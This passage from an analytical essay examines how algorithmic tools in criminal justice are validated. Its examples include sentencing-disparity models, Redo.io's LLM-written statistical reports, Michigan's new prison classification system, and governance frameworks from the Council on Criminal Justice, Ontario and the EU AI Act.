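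Meyer and colleagues suggest that defence lawyers could use the models in plea bargaining and at sentencing. Prisoners could cite them when asking a court for a shorter sentence, and the president could use them to find candidates for clemency. But Horowitz told Government Technology, "We're not so sure that this algorithm will or should be used." He expected judges to resist being told they were probably biased, and said the team were critics of many such algorithms.

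The model is partly a challenge to people who defend the existing tools. Its developers say that anyone who thinks its flaws make it unsuitable should apply the same objections to instruments that score defendants. The American Civil Liberties Union, where Horowitz works, adds in *What if Algorithms Worked For Accused People, Instead of Against Them?* that meeting the field's validation standards does not make any of these tools good. This is a strong reply to someone who trusts an instrument because of its AUC. But someone who defends pretrial tools by citing a trial of their effects can still reject the sentencing model, since nobody has run such a trial for it.

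### Statistical evidence for California's Racial Justice Act

California has given sentencing statistics a formal role in court. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court required defendants to prove intentional discrimination in their own case, so evidence of a wider pattern was not enough. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 rejects that approach. As Komarla (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, a defendant can use statistics to argue that prosecutors brought more serious charges, or that the court imposed a harsher sentence, than in similar cases in the same county. The defendant must first present facts that show a substantial likelihood of a violation. The defence can then request data from prosecutors, and the court decides at a hearing whether a violation occurred. A later law extended the Act to old cases.

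A state committee found only three statistical claims that a trial court had decided on the merits after a hearing. Two failed because the court rejected the expert's method and faulted the defence for giving no examples of people whom prosecutors had charged differently for similar conduct.

Komarla founded Redo.io, a non-profit that offers lawyers a free platform for preparing this evidence from about 95,000 state prison records. A lawyer chooses whom to compare, such as people from Contra Costa County whose robbery sentences include extra time for a firearm. Ordinary software calculates the disparity between white people and another group in three ways. Relative risk divides one group's rate by the other's, the odds ratio does the same with odds, and a chi-square test checks whether chance could explain the difference. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then writes a report from the results.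 It does none of the calculations, because general-purpose models had reached only 58% accuracy on a benchmark of statistical questions.

To evaluate the system, Komarla generated 30 reports. People with at least upper-level undergraduate training in statistics graded them from 0 to 1, and so did GPT-5-mini itself. The human graders' average was 0.76, and the model's was 0.71. The table shows some of the separate grades.

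| What the report had to do | Human graders | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute disparities to the system, not to a group's inherent criminality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Explain the limits of the data | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Compare the three methods | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Put the odds ratio in the context of sample size | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The weakness on sample size is serious, because a disparity based on a few people can disappear when one more case is added. The perfect grade for attribution shows only that the model followed an instruction, since the prompt told it to attribute disparities to systemic factors. That instruction prevents a racist inference, but a prosecutor could still ask whether one group's offences were more serious. The three calculations cannot rule this out unless the lawyer has chosen closely matched cases.

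The sample report that Komarla publishes may contain a worse error. It compares how often white and Hispanic people received a sentence type called "DSL", and finds a relative risk of 0.69 and an odds ratio of 0.521. Together these figures imply that about 35% of the white people and 51% of the Hispanic people had this type. The report concludes that the disparity disadvantages Hispanic people. But DSL appears to stand for a determinate (fixed-term) sentence, which the database lists alongside life sentences and the longer terms for people with earlier "strikes". If so, the white people in the sample were more likely to have one of the harsher types, and the report has the disparity backwards. None of the grading criteria covers whether the outcome is good or bad for the person who receives it.

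### Deciding what counts as excessive

Bao and colleagues' objection to arrest labels largely doesn't apply to these tools, because courts record their own sentences. But labeling a sentence excessive raises a similar problem. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes current practice is roughly reasonable. If every federal judge doubled every sentence and the researchers refitted the model, it would flag about the same share of sentences as before. The ACLU notes that Norway caps sentences for most crimes at 21 years and Portugal at 25, so a sentence that is ordinary in the United States can be extreme elsewhere.

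The objection about values therefore remains. The researchers chose the top 10% as the cutoff and call that choice arbitrary, though other cutoffs gave similar accuracy. Their lists are also open to argument, since a prosecutor might say a plea agreement is a proper reason for a shorter sentence. Past sentences had the same problem when researchers used them as correct answers for language models.

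A claim about unequal treatment needs a weaker standard, because the person making it has to show only that similar people received different sentences, not which sentence was right. But someone must define "similar", and the Racial Justice Act does not specify which differences between cases a comparison must take into account. The Redo.io platform lets lawyers try many definitions quickly. If there were no real disparity, a lawyer who ran 20 independent comparisons would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one that passed the usual test of statistical significance. A court would therefore need to know how many comparisons the lawyer had tried.

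### What earlier decisions hide

Selective records also remain a problem. Redo.io has data only on people in prison, so its comparisons leave out anyone who received probation. Suppose a county convicts 100 Black people and 100 white people of the same offence, and half of the cases in each group are serious. Judges give everyone with a serious case six years. For the minor cases, they send 40 of the 50 Black people to prison for a year, but only 10 of the 50 white people, and give the rest probation. The judges have treated Black people more harshly, yet the average prison sentence is 3.8 years for Black people and 5.2 years for white people, because the larger number of one-year sentences lowers the Black average. A lawyer who saw only the prison records would wrongly conclude that the judges had treated white people more harshly.

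Prosecutors are harder to study than judges. About 97% of federal cases in 2016 ended in a plea bargain, and the negotiations leave few records. Meyer and colleagues cite evidence that after new sentencing rules took effect, more drug cases had a recorded weight just above the threshold for harsher treatment, especially when the defendant was Black or Hispanic. Their first model treats the guideline calculation as a legitimate reason for a longer sentence, so if a prosecutor pushes the weight over the threshold, the model does not flag the resulting sentence. In California, charging records are scattered across police departments and district attorneys' offices, so the platform is poorly suited to claims about charges.

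These gaps are easier to fix than missing data on crime, because a state could require prosecutors to record their first charge, each plea offer and the final charge. The main obstacle is that the institutions under study control the records. The team that scored judges had obtained its data for an earlier study, which the state paused because it thought questions about judges' behaviour were too politically risky.

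### Who pays for a mistake

These tools measure how officials use their discretion, but that discretion also limits the tools' effect. A judge can disregard a warning about bias as easily as a risk score, and public defenders hardly used the sentencing software they had asked for. Barabas doubts that proving harm with data leads to change, since such evidence has seldom persuaded courts and can displace the testimony of people who lived through the harm. The Racial Justice Act partly addresses this problem by giving statistics legal force, though three decided claims are too few to show that it works.

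The case for measuring courts and prosecutors instead of defendants depends partly on who is harmed by errors. Someone may go to jail because a pretrial tool wrongly rated them as high risk. If a sentencing model wrongly flags a sentence, a judge may spend an afternoon reviewing it and leave it unchanged. A county could therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence for the sentencing model than for the pretrial tool, even if both had an AUC of 0.64.

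Measuring courts and prosecutors can still harm defendants. A defendant whose lawyer reports a high risk of a long sentence may accept a bad plea offer out of fear. A prosecutor could cite the lack of a flag as proof that a sentence is fair, or use the first model to find sentences that look too short and ask for longer ones. A rule that only the defence may rely on the results, and only to seek a shorter sentence, would prevent these uses by prosecutors, but it would not stop defendants from accepting bad plea offers out of fear.

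Shifting the burden of error from defendants to courts and prosecutors does not make a measurement more valid. Like the instruments it imitates, the federal model has an uncertain label and incomplete records, as its developers acknowledge. The comparison of fee waivers is more valid because its conclusion is about the recorded decisions themselves. Courts that assign cases at random could publish the same kind of comparison for bail and sentencing, which would show how much a defendant's outcome depends on the judge without predicting anyone's behaviour.

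## Assessing a tool in the place where it is used

A comparison of judges in one courthouse is convincing partly because its conclusions are limited to that courthouse. Contextual assessment limits conclusions about a tool in the same way. Evaluators examine the tool where an agency uses it, together with the institution, rules, users and affected people. They may run a field trial, interview staff, audit local records and hear from the people the tool will score. This takes much longer than a technical test, which needs only software and data, so agencies have good reason to ask how much of the work a technical test could replace.

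*Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the state planned to start testing a new way of classifying prisoners on December 1, 2026, in selected men's prisons. Michigan has about 32,000 prisoners and four security levels for its general population, numbered I, II, IV and V. A person's level affects how freely they can move, how closely staff watch them, and whether they can take vocational or college courses. The new system, developed with the non-profit Recidiviz, uses continually updated records, while the old one relies on information that staff collect at scheduled intervals. Officials expect the new system to predict violence about 30% more accurately than the old one, but their announcement did not explain how they calculated this.

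A 30% improvement could mean several things. If the current levels had an AUC of 0.60, multiplying it by 1.3 would give 0.78, a large gain. Increasing only the 0.10 above chance by 30% would give 0.63, a change staff might never notice. Officials might also have counted how many people who later became violent were in the higher levels, which they could increase by putting more people in those levels. A published test would show which meaning they intended, but not whether the new system makes prisons safer.

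### Better data and fuller reporting

Bao and colleagues suggested simulations, better documentation for papers that use real criminal justice data, and cooperation with criminal justice researchers, who know what is missing from the records. They did not ask researchers to run a field trial for every paper.

Documentation often takes the form of a datasheet, a set of standard questions about who collected a dataset, how, and what it is suitable for. In their 2022 survey of 30 US criminal justice datasets, Zilka and colleagues wrote datasheets for 15. They found that the official guides to such data can run to hundreds of pages and often omit likely uses or pitfalls. They also had to adapt the usual questions, for instance by replacing one about whether the data were directly observable with one about whether people had reported the information themselves.

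The survey also shows that researchers have alternatives to COMPAS. The Virginia Pre-Trial Data Project followed 22,986 adults charged with an offence in October 2017. It has 700 variables for each person, including whether a court released them, any bond, and later arrests and convictions. JUSTFAIR, a database of more than 570,000 federal sentencing records, identifies the judge in each case, so researchers can use it to compare judges. Neither dataset removes the problems with arrest records or missing outcomes, but researchers studying pretrial release or sentencing now have less reason to use ProPublica's files just because they are familiar.

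A datasheet can warn users only about problems that someone has found. The cutoff error in ProPublica's two-year file went largely unnoticed for three years. Even a known problem may not change what researchers do, as the continued use of COMPAS shows. Documentation would not have much effect unless journals and conferences rejected unsuitable uses.

Psychologists have a similar standard for studies of violence risk instruments. The Risk Assessment Guidelines for the Evaluation of Efficacy (RAGEE) is a 50-item checklist of what such a study should report, including the people assessed, how assessors used the instrument and the outcome they tried to predict. Readers of a complete report can judge whether the study's population resembles the one in their own county. But researchers can complete the checklist for a study that used a poor label, so completing it doesn't make the instrument valid.

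### Questions to ask before building

Coston and colleagues want agencies to discuss validity before anyone builds a model. They object that developers use many checklists to confirm they have done everything needed before release, which assumes there will be a release. Their own outline starts with the question of whether an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all.

An agency first describes the decision, then imagines an oracle that can answer any question about the future. In Coston and colleagues' child welfare example, a hotline worker decides whether the agency should investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The worker would ask the oracle whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year.

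The agency then compares that question with the outcomes in its records. One possible substitute is whether anyone reports the family again within six months. The agency has this information for every family, but people are more likely to report poor families and families of colour, whatever the real risk to the child. Another substitute is whether the agency removes the child from home within two years, but that outcome exists only for families it investigates.

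The agency must also consider whether its own decision changes the outcome. An investigation may lead to services that make a child safer. A model trained on what happened after past investigations could then rate similar families as low risk and recommend not investigating them, even though the earlier families did well because they received help.

Later questions concern the inputs, the population and the expected benefit. In mid-2019, the state in the example added teachers and sports coaches to the people legally required to report abuse. Records from 2015 to 2020 therefore mix calls made under two policies, but the model would be used only under the new one. The expected benefit is that an algorithm could summarise files that hotline workers have no time to read. An algorithm seems to have helped in roughly this way in the child protection trial by Grimon and Mills.

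For Michigan, the question for the oracle might be whether a person will seriously injure someone in the next year if staff house them at Level II. The state's records show only what people did at the level where they lived. Suppose 100 people would each have a 20% chance of assaulting someone at Level II but only a 5% chance at Level V, where they have less contact with others. If all of them have been at Level V, the records will show about five assaults. A model that ignored the effect of the level would rate the group as low-risk and recommend moving them to Level II. If staff did so, the expected number of assaults would rise to 20.

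The answers depend on who gives them, so Coston and colleagues would include frontline staff and community members along with developers. They suggest that agencies publish the answers and that an independent board review them, as ethics boards review research on human subjects. They note that reviewers have biases too. Their protocol is only an outline, illustrated with invented answers, and they had not yet developed it with practitioners. They also say that the protocol cannot by itself justify using an algorithm. But it could stop a project before much work goes into it if nobody can name a recorded outcome close enough to what the agency wants to know.

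### Working through a decision framework

The most detailed guidance for US agencies comes from the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan think tank. Its task force on AI includes judges, police, developers and formerly incarcerated people. The council's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists Kristian Lum, who worked on the 2021 paper by Bao and colleagues, as a member. The council's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) divides the process into five phases: defining the problem, rating risk and opportunity, buying the tool, putting it into use, and monitoring it.

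In the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), the task force later applied the framework to hypothetical cases of police report writing, public defenders' use of general AI tools, and prison classification. The case studies do not rate or endorse products, because the same technology can raise different questions for different users and populations. The classification study considers effects on safety, living conditions, access to services and preparation for release. Michigan's public announcement gives enough detail to try the framework's main steps on a real system.

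An agency considering a tool first has to define a specific, measurable problem and explain why the tool would solve it better than the alternatives. Michigan cited a 77% rise in assaults on US prison staff between 2019 and 2024, and a 54% rise in assaults between prisoners. These are national figures, so the state would also need figures for its own prisons. It would then have to explain why better classification would reduce the violence. It plausibly would if staff are housing dangerous people at low security levels, but it may change little if violence has risen because there are too few officers.

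In the next phase, the agency first screens for prohibited uses. It must ask, for example, whether the system makes decisions about liberty without substantial human review, and whether it makes decisions harder to contest. If the answer to any question is yes and the agency cannot fix the problem, it should not use the system. Michigan's answers would depend partly on whether staff can overrule a proposed level and whether a prisoner can see and correct the records behind it.

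The agency then rates the system's risk and opportunity as low or substantial. Michigan's system would count as a substantial risk because it affects access to programmes and uses sensitive personal data. The Council deliberately sets a low threshold for substantial risk, suggesting that a score of 4 or more out of 10 might count. A substantial opportunity requires a demonstrable improvement supported by a pilot or independent research, so an unexplained 30% would not qualify. A system with substantial risk and low opportunity falls into the category "generally avoid", which means the agency should not proceed unless it has examined alternatives and written down a justification.

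Read strictly, this rule would be circular, because Michigan needs a pilot to show that the system works but should generally avoid the system without such evidence. The state could avoid this problem by first running the software in the background. Staff would keep using the existing levels while evaluators recorded the level the new system would have assigned. The test would not change anyone's custody, and the state would learn how many people the system would move to a different level and how well its ratings match later incidents. Evaluators would still have to allow for the effect of the existing levels on those incidents.

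If Michigan went ahead, the framework would call for a contract with performance standards and a right to terminate, then a pilot with success criteria set in advance. For a substantial-risk system, experts independent of the vendor and the agency should test it, compare it with other approaches and publish the results. There should also be a community advisory committee, and the agency should reassess the system at least once a year. These conditions are demanding, but the Council cannot impose them and tells users to adapt the framework to their capacity. The pilot is also somewhat weakened by coming after the agency has signed a contract and trained its staff, when it may be reluctant to stop.

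### Whether a simple scoring rule counts as AI

Michigan might reply that the framework does not apply. *Is AI deciding who's dangerous in Michigan prisons?* (Knutsson, 2026) describes the system as a rules-based algorithm and reports Recidiviz's claim that the system does not use AI to classify prisoners.

The Council's user guide covers automated systems whose predictions, recommendations or classifications influence decisions, which seems to include Michigan's. Its glossary defines an AI system more narrowly, as one that infers how to generate its outputs. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026), which the research organisation RAND produced for the Council, notes that people often discuss and govern AI tools as a single category, although the tools differ widely in sophistication and in how much they influence human judgement.

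Wrongly moving a prisoner to Level V does the same harm whether the error came from a neural network or from adding up points. Rules that apply only to sophisticated software would miss many of the instruments that courts and prisons have used for decades, such as Burgess's method, which a person could carry out with a pencil. A simple scoring method may need a less elaborate technical audit because people can check its arithmetic and dispute its weights, but its effects on custody need just as much study.

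### Turning assessment into a legal duty

The Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency, published *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) in October after consulting police, lawyers, courts and community groups. Its *Project Overview* summarises the 29 recommendations. The Commission wants the province to pass a law setting minimum requirements for AI in criminal justice, define categories of risk, keep a public registry of systems and require standardised risk assessments, with a dedicated body to supervise the systems. It also wants special rules for AI evidence, and meaningful access to justice for accused people and their lawyers in cases that involve AI.

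A registry and a supervisor would address weaknesses in a voluntary framework. A defence lawyer can't challenge a tool without knowing that the police or prosecution used it, and an agency is less likely to skip an inconvenient step if someone else checks. Coston and colleagues note that Canadian government agencies have had to complete an algorithmic impact assessment when they use an algorithm since 2019. The Ontario recommendations are not yet law, so nobody can say how well they would work.

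The European Union's AI Act combines a ban, technical standards and contextual assessment. Since February 2025 it has prohibited using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Other AI systems that estimate the risk of offending or reoffending can count as high-risk under the Act. Developers of high-risk systems must state how accurate the systems are and which metrics they used, and the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring accuracy.

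Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, it must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how and for how long the body will use the system, whom the system could harm, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The Act therefore treats a benchmark and an impact assessment as separate duties. But an agency can complete the assessment without running a trial, so its forecasts of harm may be untested. The original timetable applied these high-risk duties from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so an agency should check which date is in force.

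In *A Line in the Sand* (2025), the Center for Justice Innovation called for a moratorium on any use of AI in the criminal legal system that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm, to allow time for a thorough assessment. A moratorium would protect people from untested tools, but if it also covered trials, the assessment could not include evidence of what happens when officials use the tools. Exempting background tests, which don't change anyone's treatment, would avoid part of this problem. Trials that change people's treatment would need a stronger justification and an independent review.

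### What British evaluations have not measured

Official guidance often assumes that agencies will evaluate the tools they buy. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, Sargeant (2026) identified 45 tools in use or development in the UK's civil, family and administrative justice systems, but found public evaluations for only a small minority of them.

The existing evaluations mostly measured performance on narrow tasks, or recorded how much time staff said they had saved and whether they liked the results. Sargeant found no study of how people in a UK justice setting were affected when AI helped to triage, advise on or decide their cases. No evaluation of a tool in use examined whether human oversight was effective, although official guidance treats it as the main safeguard.

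Courts and agencies increasingly use general-purpose commercial models, but researchers often study specialised legal systems. A good result for a specialised system is weak evidence of how well the general model a judge uses will perform. Outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's weights or training data, but they can still give it test cases and watch how people use it.

Judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot since April 2025. That September, a tax tribunal judge became the first there to confirm in a reported decision that they had used it. The judge used it to summarise the parties' documents and did all the evaluative work themselves. A technical test of this use would compare the summary with the documents and count omissions and errors.

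Even a perfect summary might affect how people see the tribunal. According to Sargeant, research suggests that limited, assistive uses of AI in tribunals may reduce the public's sense of fairness and dignity. Someone who believes that a judge read only a summary may feel that nobody heard their case. Sargeant warns that such research with members of the public cannot replace evidence from people who have been through a process involving AI. Their reactions could be milder, particularly if the tool shortened a long wait for a decision.

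Perceived fairness also differs from actual fairness. People might trust a biased judge who listens politely and distrust an accurate summary. A tribunal that wants people to accept its decisions has reason to measure both kinds of fairness, and accuracy tests don't measure either. Sargeant's review did not cover criminal courts, but it concludes that the same problems are likely there because agencies are adopting similar tools under similar conditions.

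### What a technical test can rule out

Technical tests have advantages. Once Michigan has assembled its records, evaluators can compare ten scoring rules in an afternoon, and other researchers can repeat the work. The state can also run a test before anyone's custody depends on the result. If the new system ranked prisoners by risk of later violence no better than the existing levels do, officials would have no basis for promising better predictions and could avoid paying for a pilot.

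A tool improves a prison only if the software reads the records correctly, the score carries information about violence, staff respond sensibly, and the resulting moves do more good than harm. A failed test is therefore often more informative than a successful one, because a serious failure in the software can be enough to reject the tool, while a successful software test leaves the other steps untested.

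Even so, evaluators can reject a tool for inaccuracy only if the label is good enough. As in the example of North and South, Michigan could reject the better of two systems if officers record minor scuffles at Level V but overlook them at Level I. Hospital records of serious injuries would probably be a better label, though they would leave out threats and sexual violence that victims do not report.

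Some technical tests don't require a disputed label. Evaluators can calculate a sample of scores by hand, check that the system has matched each record to the right person, and enter the same facts twice to see whether the result changes. If they checked 300 randomly chosen files and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. Among 32,000 prisoners, a 1% error rate would still mean errors for 320 people.

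A tool with no predictive value could also change decisions. Judges may respond to a recommendation regardless of the prediction behind it, as they did in Kentucky, so a useless score paired with a lenient default could still reduce jailing. An accuracy test would show that the predictions contributed nothing. Officials who wanted the default could then adopt it openly as a policy, without claiming that an algorithm had identified whom to release.

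### When assessment becomes paperwork

Contextual assessments are slow and expensive, and their conclusions may not apply elsewhere. Coston and colleagues warn that a checklist designed for compliance can miss what is difficult about a case, and that a thorough internal audit may cost more than a small public agency can afford. The Council leaves open how smaller agencies would find independent experts.

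An agency that wants to use a tool can usually fill in a form in its favour. The Council's checklist for the implementation phase has a box for confirming that the system is "performing as expected". If officials never stated how much they expected violence to fall, they could tick it after almost any result. The Council tries to prevent this by requiring measurable criteria before the pilot starts, but this works only if the criteria are public or an outsider holds the agency to them.

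Two careful teams may also reach different conclusions about the same tool, because the Council tells agencies to use their collective judgement when evidence, cost and public support conflict. One state might rate the tool a substantial opportunity and another a low one. The states' circumstances could explain the difference, but so could the personalities of the team members. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same file and measuring how often they agree. A contextual assessment is also a measurement, so people who demand evidence that a benchmark is valid should demand it for a risk rating too.

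Agencies can make some of this work comparable even though prisons differ. They could share an audit of the software, because it calculates the same way everywhere, and repeat only the parts of the assessment that depend on local conditions. They could also all report a few basic quantities, such as how often staff disagree with the tool and how often they then follow it anyway.

Fleming and Broaddus, writing for the trade site Corrections1, recommend that facilities record what a tool advised, what staff decided and why the two differed. Such a log can reveal effects that no benchmark would. Suppose a new system recommends moving 2,500 people to a lower security level and 1,500 to a higher one. Staff fear being blamed for an assault, so they accept 30% of the downward moves and 90% of the upward ones. They would move 750 people down and 1,350 up, making the prison system more restrictive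 overall even though the tool's recommendations would have made it less so.

### Which evidence answers which question in Michigan

For Michigan's system, the choice between the two kinds of assessment depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question about the system | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the software calculate each level correctly? | A technical audit of a random sample of files |
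| Does it predict recorded violence better than the current levels? | A technical test on later Michigan records, allowing for where people were housed |
| Do the records capture the violence that matters? | Hospital records, confidential surveys, and interviews with prisoners and officers |
| Do staff follow the proposed levels? | A log of recommendations, decisions and reasons from the pilot |
| Are fewer people hurt? | A comparison of similar prisons with and without the system |
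| Are the additional restrictions justified? | A public decision that weighs safety against lost freedom and education, after hearing from those affected |

A score on the second question can't answer the fifth, because it doesn't measure how staff will respond or how a change of level affects people. A trial can't fully replace the audit either. Assaults in a prison might fall while a software fault keeps 50 people at the wrong level, and evaluators who looked only at the total number of assaults would not find those people.

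A trial in prisons is also harder to design than a trial of bail decisions. Moving one violent person changes the risk for everyone who lives near them, so if individuals in the same prison were randomly assigned to the old or new system, each group's results would depend partly on the other's. Michigan could assign whole prisons instead, but then it would have few units to compare. A prison that averages 20 assaults a year could record from about 11 to 29 by chance alone, even if each assault were independent of the others. The state would probably need several years, or many prisons, to detect a moderate effect. A few months with fewer assaults in a handful of prisons would be weak evidence of success, even though it came from the place where the tool is used.

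The new system's constant updates also create more chances for error. Suppose each review had an independent 2% chance of wrongly raising someone's level. With one review a year, 2% of people would experience such an error, but with twelve reviews, about 22% would experience at least one. Real reviews reuse much of the same information, so the increase would be smaller. Still, a test that scores each person once could entirely miss these additional errors, which could make a prisoner lose a place on a college course halfway through.

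Averages can hide this kind of harm. In *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, which covers its AI features for case notes and planning, Recidiviz says that overall improvement "doesn't justify worse outcomes for any individual". Few classification systems could meet that standard literally. If the old levels were wrong for 150 people in every 1,000 and the new ones for 120, the new system would be better on average, but 40 of those 120 might have been at the right level before. Michigan can look for these people and give them a quick way to challenge the change. A technical test can list everyone whose level would rise, and staff who know them can review the reasons.

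A technical test could reasonably replace a new contextual assessment in one common situation, when a software update changes few results and the tool is used as before. Suppose Michigan completes a good trial and Recidiviz later corrects an error in the software. If the new version assigns a different level to only 40 of the 32,000 prisoners, and the staff, rules and programmes are unchanged, the state could check those 40 files without repeating the trial. The earlier trial would still provide evidence about how staff respond and what effects the levels have. A technical test would not be enough if the update changed the levels of thousands of people, or if Michigan began using the same score to decide who gets parole.
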